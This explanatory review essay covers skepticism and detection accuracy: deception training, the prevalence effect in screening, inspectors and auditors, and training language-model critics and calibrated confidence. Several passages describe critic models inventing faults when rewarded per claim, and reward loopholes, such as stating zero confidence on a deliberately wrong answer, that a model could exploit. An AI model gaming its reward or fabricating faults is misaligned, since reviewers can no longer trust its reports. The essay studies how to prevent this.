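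Removing the picture had the opposite effect. When students and investigators only listened, both groups believed more of the true confessions and fewer of the false ones, while their overall readiness to believe hardly changed. Taking away misleading evidence improved their discrimination without any training. Kassin and colleagues point out that police manuals recommend visual signs such as slouching and looking away, which do not distinguish liars from people telling the truth.

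All participants judged the same ten confessions, so a few unusually convincing liars could have affected the results. The inmates also had little at stake. Both problems make the exact percentages a poor guide to police work, but neither explains why investigators did worse than students with the same tapes.

### What deception training can improve

The Kassin studies tested one family of methods. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies, with 3,614 participants, that compared trained people with untrained ones. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Participants judged only about 20 statements each, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which makes the gain roughly 4 points. Untrained people get about 54% right, and police officers do no better.

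Eleven of the studies reported accuracy separately for lies and truthful statements. Training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and left the recognition of truthful statements almost unchanged, at 0.06. Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain this result, because it would have made people worse at recognizing the truth.

Earlier research suggests that people ordinarily recognize 48% of lies and 61% of truthful statements, which gives a d′ (a measure of the ability to tell lies from truths) of 0.23. If a course raised recognition of lies to 55% and left recognition of truthful statements unchanged, d′ would rise to 0.41. If the same rise came only from a greater readiness to disbelieve, recognition of truthful statements would fall to 54%. On average, then, training seems to have slightly improved people's ability to tell lies from truths.

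Results varied widely around that average, though. Six of the eleven studies found that training significantly improved the recognition of truthful statements, and three found that training significantly worsened it. The results differed partly because trainees were looking for different things.

| Aim of the training | Studies | Effect on recognizing lies | Effect on recognizing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
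| To detect lies | 6 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| To detect the truth | 4 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

A course can shift people's answers even if its content is worthless. In an experiment by Masip and colleagues (2009), which Hauch and colleagues describe, some participants learned useless signs of lying and others learned useless signs of truthfulness. Each group's answers shifted strongly toward whatever it was told to look for. Any fraud course that teaches only warning signs could have the same effect. This may be why, after a forensic course, the auditing students rated risk factors higher than experts did.

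Courses that taught trainees to assess what people say improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, about twice as much as courses on behavior and tone of voice (0.28) or on mixtures of methods (0.34). Truthful accounts tend to be more detailed and coherent than false ones, and the people giving them more often correct themselves or admit that they have forgotten something. Trainees who learn to check for these features have better evidence to work with than those who learn to watch for fidgeting.

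The comparison is confounded because every course that aimed to detect the truth also taught verbal cues. Some of the gain on truthful statements could therefore come from trainees becoming more willing to believe people. Hauch and colleagues could not measure this shift directly because most of the studies did not report the necessary figures. Most of the studies also used students as participants, and only about a tenth used police or parole officers.

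Telling people only whether each judgment had been right raised accuracy by 0.19, and the effect disappeared when the researchers dropped one unusually favorable study. Someone who learns that she misjudged a speaker still doesn't know which part of the story should have made her suspicious. Audit supervisors who mention only whether an inquiry found a misstatement give the same kind of feedback. The length of training may also matter. Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no effect, while longer ones had moderate effects, but only 14 studies reported their length.

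Some training appears to fail even when it teaches a specific skill. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to training in recognizing very brief facial expressions, a bogus course or no training. Those who took the real course were no better than the others at judging whether people were lying.

Researchers on false confessions now recommend relying less on such judgments. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) proposes, among other reforms, requiring police to have evidence for their suspicion before they start an interrogation that presumes guilt. Officers would need something besides a suspect's manner, such as a fingerprint or a false alibi. This resembles the requirement that auditors obtain persuasive evidence, though that requirement guards against too much trust rather than too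 much suspicion.

False alarms are far more serious in a criminal investigation than in an audit. An auditor who wrongly suspects an allowance for bad debts wastes some hours, but police who suspect someone too readily may send an innocent person to prison and stop looking for the culprit. Kassin and colleagues cite a study of wrongful convictions that identified 109 real offenders who had escaped prosecution, 102 of whom went on to commit 337 further offenses.

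### Why searchers miss rare targets

In most deception experiments, half of the statements are lies, but weapons in luggage and tumors in routine scans are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment with X-ray images of baggage, misses rose from 20% when half of the bags held a target to 46% when 2% did, although the targets were no harder to see.

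A change in threshold can produce this result. Suppose searchers who find 80% of the targets in the baggage task also flag 10% of harmless bags. The hit rates here come from the experiment, but the 10% is invented. If the searchers' discrimination stays the same but they now find only 54% of the targets, they must flag about 2% of harmless bags. In 1,000 bags with 20 targets, the stricter threshold avoids about 76 needless searches and misses five more targets.

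Some of that shift is sensible. A searcher who wants to minimize the total cost of errors should flag a bag when its appearance is more likely to come from a target than from a harmless object by at least this ratio:

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of bags with a target. If both errors are equally bad, the ratio is 1 when half of the bags hold a target and 49 when 2% do. If missing a weapon is 49 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, the ratio at 2% falls back to 1, and searchers should be as ready to flag a bag as they would be if half of the bags held weapons. But people adjust to how rare targets are without adjusting enough for how bad a miss is.

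Searchers also answer "nothing there" faster when targets are rare, so they might be missing targets just because they hurry. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this by putting targets in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, but the frequent "target" answers did not get faster, according to the abstract, which security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). The experimenters concluded that prevalence moves the threshold for answering "target" in both directions and that hurry alone can't explain the effect.

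Later work distinguishes two effects of low prevalence. When targets are rare, searchers need more evidence to call an object a target, and they also give up sooner when they have found nothing. A baggage screener who stops early may never look at the part of the bag that holds a knife. Auditors who expect an account to be clean face a similar risk, since they may dismiss an odd invoice or stop before reaching it. Requiring less evidence before questioning an invoice will help with the first error, but only further searching will correct the second.

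A few of the misses are slips. Someone who has pressed the "no" key hundreds of times may press it again just as they notice the target. In one simple search task, letting people correct their last answer largely removed the prevalence effect.

The rarity of a particular kind of target also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches in a phone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting items that hardly ever appeared. They note that cancer appears in roughly 0.5% of mammograms, but one specific sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. Telling a radiologist to be more suspicious in general might not help much with a sign she has almost never seen. She probably needs to see examples of it, just as an auditor who has seen many late invoices may still need to see what an invented customer looks like in the books.

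### Practice with frequent threats

In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 new American screeners at the end of their official training, because laboratory volunteers have little reason to care about missing a picture of a knife. The screeners searched five sets of simulated bags. In the first three, threats appeared in no more than 5% of bags, and the screeners were not told whether their answers were right. In the fourth, half the bags held a threat and the screeners got full feedback. In the fifth, threats were rare again.

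The screeners missed more threats when threats were rare, so their training had not protected them from the prevalence effect. They did better in the last set than in the first three, which suggests that the effect of the burst of frequent threats had carried over. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* described this as an "eagle-eye acuity" that persisted when the threat level dropped. But Wolfe and colleagues found that the screeners had become more willing to say that a bag held a threat, which accounts for at least part of the improvement.

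That can still be a good result. The screeners had been trained to find weapons, but their threshold had drifted so far that they missed some they could have recognized. Correcting it requires extra bag searches, and few passengers would object to those if they meant finding more weapons.

The design leaves some doubt about what caused the change. All the screeners had the practice set, so no group went through five sets with rare threats throughout. By the fifth set they had also seen many more bags. The practice set combined frequent threats with feedback, and either might have worked alone. The last set came immediately after the practice set, and the change may fade after a week of looking at harmless luggage.

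The result matters for the usual training in auditing, where misstatements are very frequent in the practice cases. Months of clean accounts then raise the auditors' threshold for objecting. A short refresher with planted misstatements and explained answers might lower it again before an important review, but auditors who had not become too lax would only lose time by objecting more.

### Inspectors at work

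Field studies cover real workplaces, but researchers usually see only what the inspector reported. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, such as safety and the use of child labor, at factories that supply global companies. Teams with more training or experience reported more violations. Auditors reported fewer when they had inspected the same factory before, when everyone on the team was male, and when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

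More reported violations probably mean better detection in this setting, because a blocked fire exit is easier to prove than an unreasonable estimate, and a factory would probably protest if an auditor invented a violation. But the researchers had no independent record of conditions, and companies may send their best-trained teams to the factories that worry them most. The statistical controls only partly correct that problem. The finding about repeat visits could mean that the factory had fixed what the same auditor found last time, or equally that familiarity had made the auditor more trusting.

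Inspectors' thresholds for citing violations also seem to change from one hour to the next. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance, or one that had got worse since its last inspection. They cited fewer as they completed more inspections in a day, and when a visit might run past their usual finishing time.

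A dirty kitchen across town doesn't affect whether the next restaurant keeps its chicken cold enough, so the extra citations must come from the inspector. Similarly, airport screeners who had recently seen targets were readier to report the next one. Citation counts don't show whether the inspector looked harder or only wrote up small faults that she would otherwise have let pass. Fatigue and the wish to go home more plausibly make inspectors look less carefully. An agency could respond by giving inspectors fewer visits late in the day, which wouldn't require changing anyone's attitude.

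Someone has to inspect again to learn whether reports have become more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes repeat inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. When plants chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual, many reports put emissions just below the legal limit although the true figures were typically higher.

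The researchers changed several rules at once for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked the auditors' pay to accuracy. These auditors falsely reported plants as compliant far less often, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Unlike most research on skepticism, it included independent measurements, which showed that the auditors' reports became more accurate, not merely that auditors objected more often. The auditors hardly needed lessons in reading a pollution meter, but they did need pay that the plants didn't control and the knowledge that someone might check their figures.

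## Training language models to find real flaws and state accurate confidence

The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more accurately once other people repeated some of their measurements and their pay depended partly on the result. Developers of language models can go further by scoring every review a model writes during training and changing the model in response. A critic model is a language model trained or instructed to find faults in work produced by a person or another model. What it learns depends on how its reviews are scored, and a badly chosen score can train it to report faults that don't exist.

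### How a critic learns

The critic reads a task and an attempt at it, such as a request for a program and the program another model wrote. It writes a critique, often as comments on quoted passages, and sometimes adds an overall verdict.

Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example critiques. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several critiques of the same work and each one gets a score. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. If four critiques of one program score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a common procedure compares each score with the average of 0.5, then makes critiques like the first more likely and critiques like the last less likely. If all four had the same score, the model would learn nothing from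 that program.

The score can come from a person, an answer key, tests that run the program, or a second model. Because human rating is slow, developers often collect a limited number of ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use its predictions as the scores.

### Why counting detected flaws produces invented ones

Suppose a model that reviews code earns one point for each real bug it reports and loses nothing for a false report. It has found one bug with 90% confidence and could add nine guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right. The guesses add 0.45 points on average, so training will encourage them. The model will catch more bugs, but a programmer will have to check ten reports instead of one.

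If each false claim loses 0.2 points, a guess with a 5% chance of being right loses 0.14 points on average (0.05 − 0.95 × 0.2), so the critic does better by leaving it out. When a real fault earns one point and a false claim loses c points, a claim is worth making only if its chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c), which is about 17% here. The penalty therefore sets the critic's threshold for making a claim, and it rewards the critic for telling real faults from apparent ones. Without a penalty, the critic could get the highest score by claiming everything and wouldn't need to tell them apart.

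The mix of flawed and sound training examples matters too. If every program in training contains a bug, a critic can always be right by answering "flawed", just as a trainee auditor can by always reporting a misstatement when every practice case contains one. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small critic that looks for answers that misreport figures from a table. It first learned to imitate judgments of a balanced set of flawed and sound answers, where objecting to everything would be right only half the time. It was then rewarded for correct verdicts on both kinds of answer.

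Another option is to score a critique by its effect on the work. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model on whether its critique turns a wrong scientific answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. An invented fault therefore counts against the critic if it makes a correct answer wrong, but not if the answer stays correct.

### CriticGPT and planted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest because newer reviewers can run code and read whole projects, but OpenAI documented in detail the tradeoff between thoroughness and false claims.

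In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. So that the bugs weren't too easy to find, the contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then compared critiques and rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any serious problem, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and its predictions were used as the scores for reinforcement learning.

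Raters knew which bug had been inserted, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. They had no answer key for a critique's other claims, and might miss a false complaint about a software library they didn't know. The scores were therefore probably more reliable for detection of inserted bugs than for false claims.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted or edited its comments caught about as many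 bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, but still more than people working without it.

The researchers found that critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include an invented one. They could adjust this balance without retraining the model. A search procedure generated 28 critiques of each program, added a bonus to the reward model's score for each passage a critique commented on, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims, much as a lower threshold would. But training did more than move the threshold, because even without the search, CriticGPT caught more of the natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and more of its claims were right.

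Both main test sets consisted of programs with known bugs, so they can't show how often CriticGPT objected to sound programs. A separate test gives some indication. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, and when it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. CriticGPT therefore seems to have directed people to worse answers than average, although its critiques may also have swayed them. In the other 76% of cases, reviewers checked a complaint and found nothing that serious, as auditors usually do in costly skepticism.

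### Checking that the claimed faults exist

A critic can also reach the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, dealt with this problem while training a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write and check mathematical proofs. Its verifier reads a problem, a proof and a grading guide, lists any faults, and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs in the same way. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score s′ came to the expert's score s:

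score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier gets no reward for rating a perfect proof as fatally flawed or a fatally flawed proof as perfect. Objecting to every proof is therefore a poor strategy as long as the training set contains enough good proofs.

But the reward does not depend on the verifier's reasons for its score. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, which is a fatal flaw. A verifier that gives the proof a score of 0 earns the full reward whether it points out this flaw or objects to a valid step instead. In the second case, the proof's author would waste time on the valid step and leave the real flaw unfixed.

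Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses on whether the claimed faults existed and justified the score. A second model learned to predict these grades, and the verifier's reward became a product:

reward = format × score reward × quality of the analysis

The format term is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. In the example, the analysis that finds the division by zero earns 1 × 1 × 1, or 1. If the second model correctly grades the analysis with the invented complaint 0, that analysis earns 1 × 1 × 0, or 0.

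With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in scoring proofs did not change. The same model graded the analyses during training and measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this model grades highly. Grades from mathematicians not involved in the training would be better evidence.

The project also shows why a separate check is useful. When the model had to prove something and assess its own proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then based 24% of its training reward on how accurate and well-founded this self-assessment was. Experts who graded the final system's proofs gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. For each problem it fully solved, its proof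 had passed all 64 of its own checks.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a proof verifier with a meta-verification reward, and accepts a proof only if eight separate readings all accept it. Suppose one reading flags 30% of flawed proofs and 2% of sound ones. If the readings are independent, this rule rejects 94% of flawed proofs (1 − 0.7⁸) and 15% of sound ones (1 − 0.98⁸). False alarms rise, but so does d′, from 1.53 to 2.61. Extra independent checks helped the doubting auditor in the earlier bad-debt example in the same way. However, eight readings by one model are unlikely to be fully independent, and rereading helps little if the model misreads the same step every time.

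The verifier scored 82.1 on a version of F1, substantially higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting. F1 combines recall (the share of relevant items found) with precision (the share of flags that are right). A score of about 82 could come from 91% recall and 75% precision or the reverse, so it doesn't show whether missed items or wrong flags are more common. *ProofVerifier* (2026) found that trained verifiers were more accurate than the models they started from at every size tested, on a set that included sound proofs and 97 flawed ones.

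For computer code, tests can replace the second model. *ExecuCritic* (2026) ties the critic's training to the results of running the program. The researchers saw no sign that the critic had learned to exploit the reward, and they suggest that tying training to these results may be why. But the method needs a test for every training program, and many of the judgments that auditors review, such as whether a bad-debt allowance is reasonable, have no comparable test.

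### Code reviewers that favor precision

A year after CriticGPT, OpenAI had put an automated code reviewer into everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted a somewhat lower hit rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that bothers them too often. They judge a possible comment by its expected value:

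P × S − V − (1 − P) × F

A reviewer should comment on a possible bug if P is greater than (V + F) / (S + F), where P is the chance that the comment is right, S is the time a correct comment saves, V is the time it takes to check the comment, and F is the damage from a false alarm, also measured in time. Suppose finding a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does ten minutes' worth of damage to the programmer's trust. The threshold is then about 21%. If finding the bug saves ten hours, the threshold falls to about 2.5%.

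The researchers use different thresholds for different purposes. A checker that scores programs during another model's training can be oversensitive, because no programmer has to read its false alarms. It may also have information about the task that a reviewer in the workplace lacks. A single model used for both jobs could therefore either miss too much in training or annoy people with false alarms at work.

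Trębacz and colleagues also let GPT-5 read the whole project and run code when reviewing a proposed change, instead of showing it only the change. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. They could then instruct the reviewer to comment only on the problems it was most certain of, or to share as many findings as possible.

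When OpenAI put the reviewer into use, its programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is only a rough guide to accuracy, because people may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct warning when they are busy. With less computing effort, the reviewer's ability to find known problems fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so both may miss some of the same errors.

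### Hit rates and false alarms in 2026

Some systems from 2026 still raise many false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares AI reviewers on code changes with known problems. Two models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found 23% to 29% of the problems, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one. The more selective OpenCodeReview system found 12% to 20%, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched. At the middle of these ranges, the less selective reviewers would find about 25 of 100 problems and make 308 unmatched comments, while the selective system would find 16 and make 37. The less selective reviewers would therefore make about 30 more unmatched comments for each additional problem they found. Some unmatched comments may describe real faults missing from the list of known problems.

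A higher hit rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer has improved. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the share of bugs caught by AI reviewers rose from 47.7% in February to 71.9% in July. Correct findings were concentrated near the top of the reviewers' lists, which suggests that the reviewers could rank their suspicions fairly well. But the rise would be less impressive if they also made many more comments on sound code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a false-positive rate with every figure for faults found, and *CR-Bench* (2026) compares the number of useful comments with the number of wrong or trivial ones.

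*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on models that check mathematical answers, cites a finding that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialized model for scoring mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
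| Language model | 66.4% | 16.2% | 1.41 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 98.0% | 39.2% | 2.33 |

AceMath-7B-RM seems much better at telling wrong answers from right ones, but the comparison isn't fair because researchers made the wrong answers in its test by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. It could also be frustrating to use. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, it would reject 49 of the wrong ones and 372 of the right ones.

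Newer models can also be too accepting. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong software fixes. The rate of "false success", or accepting a wrong fix, ranged from 45% to 78%. With more computing effort, the models named the actual defect in a larger share of the wrong fixes, so the extra effort did not simply make them reject more.

It can be hard to decide whether a reviewer has invented a fault. In an example from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two AI reviewers told a programmer to replace Java 21 with Java 25, which they called the latest long-term-support version of the programming language. A person had confirmed that Java 21 was right, so the researchers classed the complaint as a fabrication. But Java 25 became a long-term-support version in September 2025. The reviewers may have applied a newer fact to an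 older file, which would still be a mistake but not an invention.

A critic can also improve without any change to its weights. *VeriPhy* (2026) gave written lessons, based on earlier misses, to a critic that looks for physical errors in clips made by other models. On 502 flaws that had played no part in the lessons, the critic found 340 without lessons, 375 with eight lessons, and 375 with 33. The improvement evidently came from a few useful reminders, but these figures count only the flaws it found, and false alarms may have risen too.

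### Rewarding accurate confidence

Without a probability, a programmer or an auditor can't tell from a verdict how urgently to follow it up. Shao and colleagues' score reward doesn't train a verifier to express uncertainty. If there is a 70% chance that a proof deserves 0 and a 30% chance that it deserves 1, answering 0 earns 0.7 on average, while answering 0.5 earns 0.5. The verifier does best by stating the more likely verdict as if it were certain.

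Training a model to answer questions can cause the same problem. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model state its confidence q and rewarded it with correctness minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time. If she always states a confidence of 0.7, she scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when she is right and −0.49 when she is wrong, for an average of 0.49. If she always states 1.0, she scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.40. Understating her confidence also lowers her average, to 0.45 if she always states 0.5.

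For any chance p of being right, the average reward works out to:

p² − (q − p)²

The squared gap is zero when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being correct, so stating confidence honestly always earns the highest reward. The remaining term, p², increases as the model becomes more accurate. If the reward measured only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

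*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) closed this loophole by separating the two steps. The model answers a question first, and training then changes only the confidence it states in that fixed answer. The reward is the logarithm of q if the answer is right and the logarithm of 1 − q if it is wrong. The model again gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly, but this rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily, as the averages for the same reviewer show.

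| Stated confidence | Average reward, squared gap | Average reward, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | Unlimited loss |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept the confidence slightly above 0 and below 1 so that the loss stayed finite. Damani and colleagues point out that adding the logarithmic reward to a point for correctness can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. A model with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, if it gave its best answer and stated 50% confidence. It could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

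Both methods improved calibration on the kind of question used in training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured across groups of answers with similar confidence. On trivia questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues reduced this error from 0.35 to 0.02 while the share of right answers stayed at 63%. Damani and colleagues tested their method on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the new reward, with almost the same share of right answers (63.0% and 62.1%).

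Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The choice of formula may matter less than whether the model tries different levels of confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) got its cleanest improvement in calibration from a reward that is algebraically the same as Damani and colleagues'. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already gives occasionally. If the model nearly always states a confidence above 0.9, it can rarely learn that 0.6 would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models do start with such a narrow range, and that supervised fine-tuning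 beforehand helped with all five training methods it tested.

### Whether calibration carries over

A critic will review work unlike its training examples, and stated confidence is less accurate on new tasks. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method in Damani and colleagues' experiment | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, trained task | AUROC, new tasks |
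|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward for accurate confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Separate model that judges the answers | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

On six new sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, which was seven times the error on the trained task but less than half the error after ordinary training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that training on trivia cut the error from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical questions but didn't reduce it on common-sense questions (0.28 before and 0.29 after). AUROC rose on both, so the model got better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, even where its confidence was still too high or too low overall. That can be the more useful improvement in a reviewer, because people can correct a known bias in its confidence but can't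 recover a distinction it doesn't make.

These methods train a model to assess its own answers, whereas a critic assesses someone else's. The last row of the table is closest to a critic's task because that model was trained to judge solutions written by another model. It did nearly as well as a self-assessing model on the trained task but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on new tasks. In a similar test that started from mathematics, its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55. A reviewer trained to find errors in one field may therefore be poor at finding them in another.

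*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also trained a model to judge another model's mathematical solutions. The judge separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.781, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier. When used to reward the other model, the judge worked as well as the answer key on a full range of problems but less well on hard ones, where people would most want help.

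Even a perfectly calibrated critic can give misleading numbers if flaws are rarer in use than in training. Suppose half of the training items were flawed and the critic correctly learned to state a 70% chance of a flaw for certain items. If only 5% of items are flawed in practice, the odds for those items fall from 0.7/0.3 to:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.12

The chance of a flaw is then 11%, not 70%. Seeing flaws often in training can prepare a critic to recognize them, as practice with frequent targets may help airport screeners, but someone has to adjust the critic's probabilities before using them in an audit. The adjustment also assumes that real flaws look like the ones in training.

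### Tying audit claims to exact evidence

Liu and Chen (2026) applied several of these ideas to auditing in *VERA-8B*. They trained a fairly small language model to look for signs of risk in companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The model is given only text from before any SEC enforcement action. It can flag risks in nine categories, such as revenue recognition, fraud and doubts about whether a company can stay in business, or abstain if it finds too little evidence.

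Each flag must come with an exact quotation from the filing and an explanation of how the quotation supports the claim. A rulebook based partly on PCAOB standards determines which quotations count as evidence. The quotation must come from a suitable section and context, and must support the specific risk. The rulebook also excludes problems that the company describes as past or fixed. For example, "We corrected last year's material weakness" isn't evidence that the weakness, a serious gap in the company's controls, still exists.

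The model first learned to imitate examples that met these rules. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct decisions and exact evidence, with separate penalties for unsupported flags and missed risks. Liu and Chen tested the trained model on 310 filings from companies that had not appeared in training. Their reported rates imply the following counts.

| Model | Risk filings flagged | Other filings flagged | Claims without acceptable evidence |
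|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-8B | 91 of 94 (97%) | 6 of 216 (3%) | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 of 94 (53%) | 8 of 216 (4%) | 16.0% |

VERA-8B caught far more of the risk filings than the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4-Pro without raising more false alarms, so a lower threshold alone can't explain its advantage. Its d′ was about 3.8, compared with 1.9 for DeepSeek. But the rulebook used to produce the training examples also appears to have determined which test filings counted as risky, and VERA-8B, unlike DeepSeek, had learned those rules from over a thousand examples. The test therefore measures how well VERA-8B applies the rulebook to new companies, not how well it predicts which accounts are misstated.

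Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning reduced missed risk filings from five to three, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 1.0).

Liu and Chen also calibrated the model's preference between flagging and abstaining, and used it to send uncertain cases to a person. The system decided 258 filings automatically and sent the other 52 for review. All 182 of its automatic decisions not to flag a filing were right. The reported error rate of 1.94% for automatic decisions implies five errors, which must all be among the 76 automatic flags. Every claim in those flags had passed the evidence check, so a genuine quotation evidently doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Liu and Chen issued no certificate that false flags would stay rare, because the system did not meet the statistical standard they had set for one.

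A more basic limitation is that all the evidence comes from the company's own filing. VERA-8B can find a weakness that management has disclosed, which would save an auditor some reading. But if management has invented customers and written a consistent account of the sales to them, the model may find nothing to quote and so abstain.

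## Language models instructed to act as skeptical auditors

Anyone can instruct an existing model to act as a skeptical auditor, whereas training a critic takes many examples and a lot of computing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar role in going-concern assessments, where auditors decide whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business. The model extracts evidence about the company's debts, calculates ratios and generates arguments against the auditor's view. A person judges whether management's assumptions are realistic and issues the opinion. The arguments should protect the auditor from anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer one sees. But a model instructed to argue will also produce objections to a sound forecast, so the auditor needs to know whether its objections are stronger when the forecast is flawed.

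### What an instruction can change

Telling a model to be skeptical doesn't change its weights, so the instruction can't supply knowledge the model lacks unless it contains that knowledge. If a model has never learned that staff can re-date old invoices, telling it to be skeptical won't make it check for re-dated invoices. But the instruction may lead the model to use knowledge of fraud it would otherwise leave unused, write out more checks before reaching a verdict, or open more of the company's records if it has access to them. Any of these could improve discrimination, but the instruction could also just lower the model's threshold for objecting.

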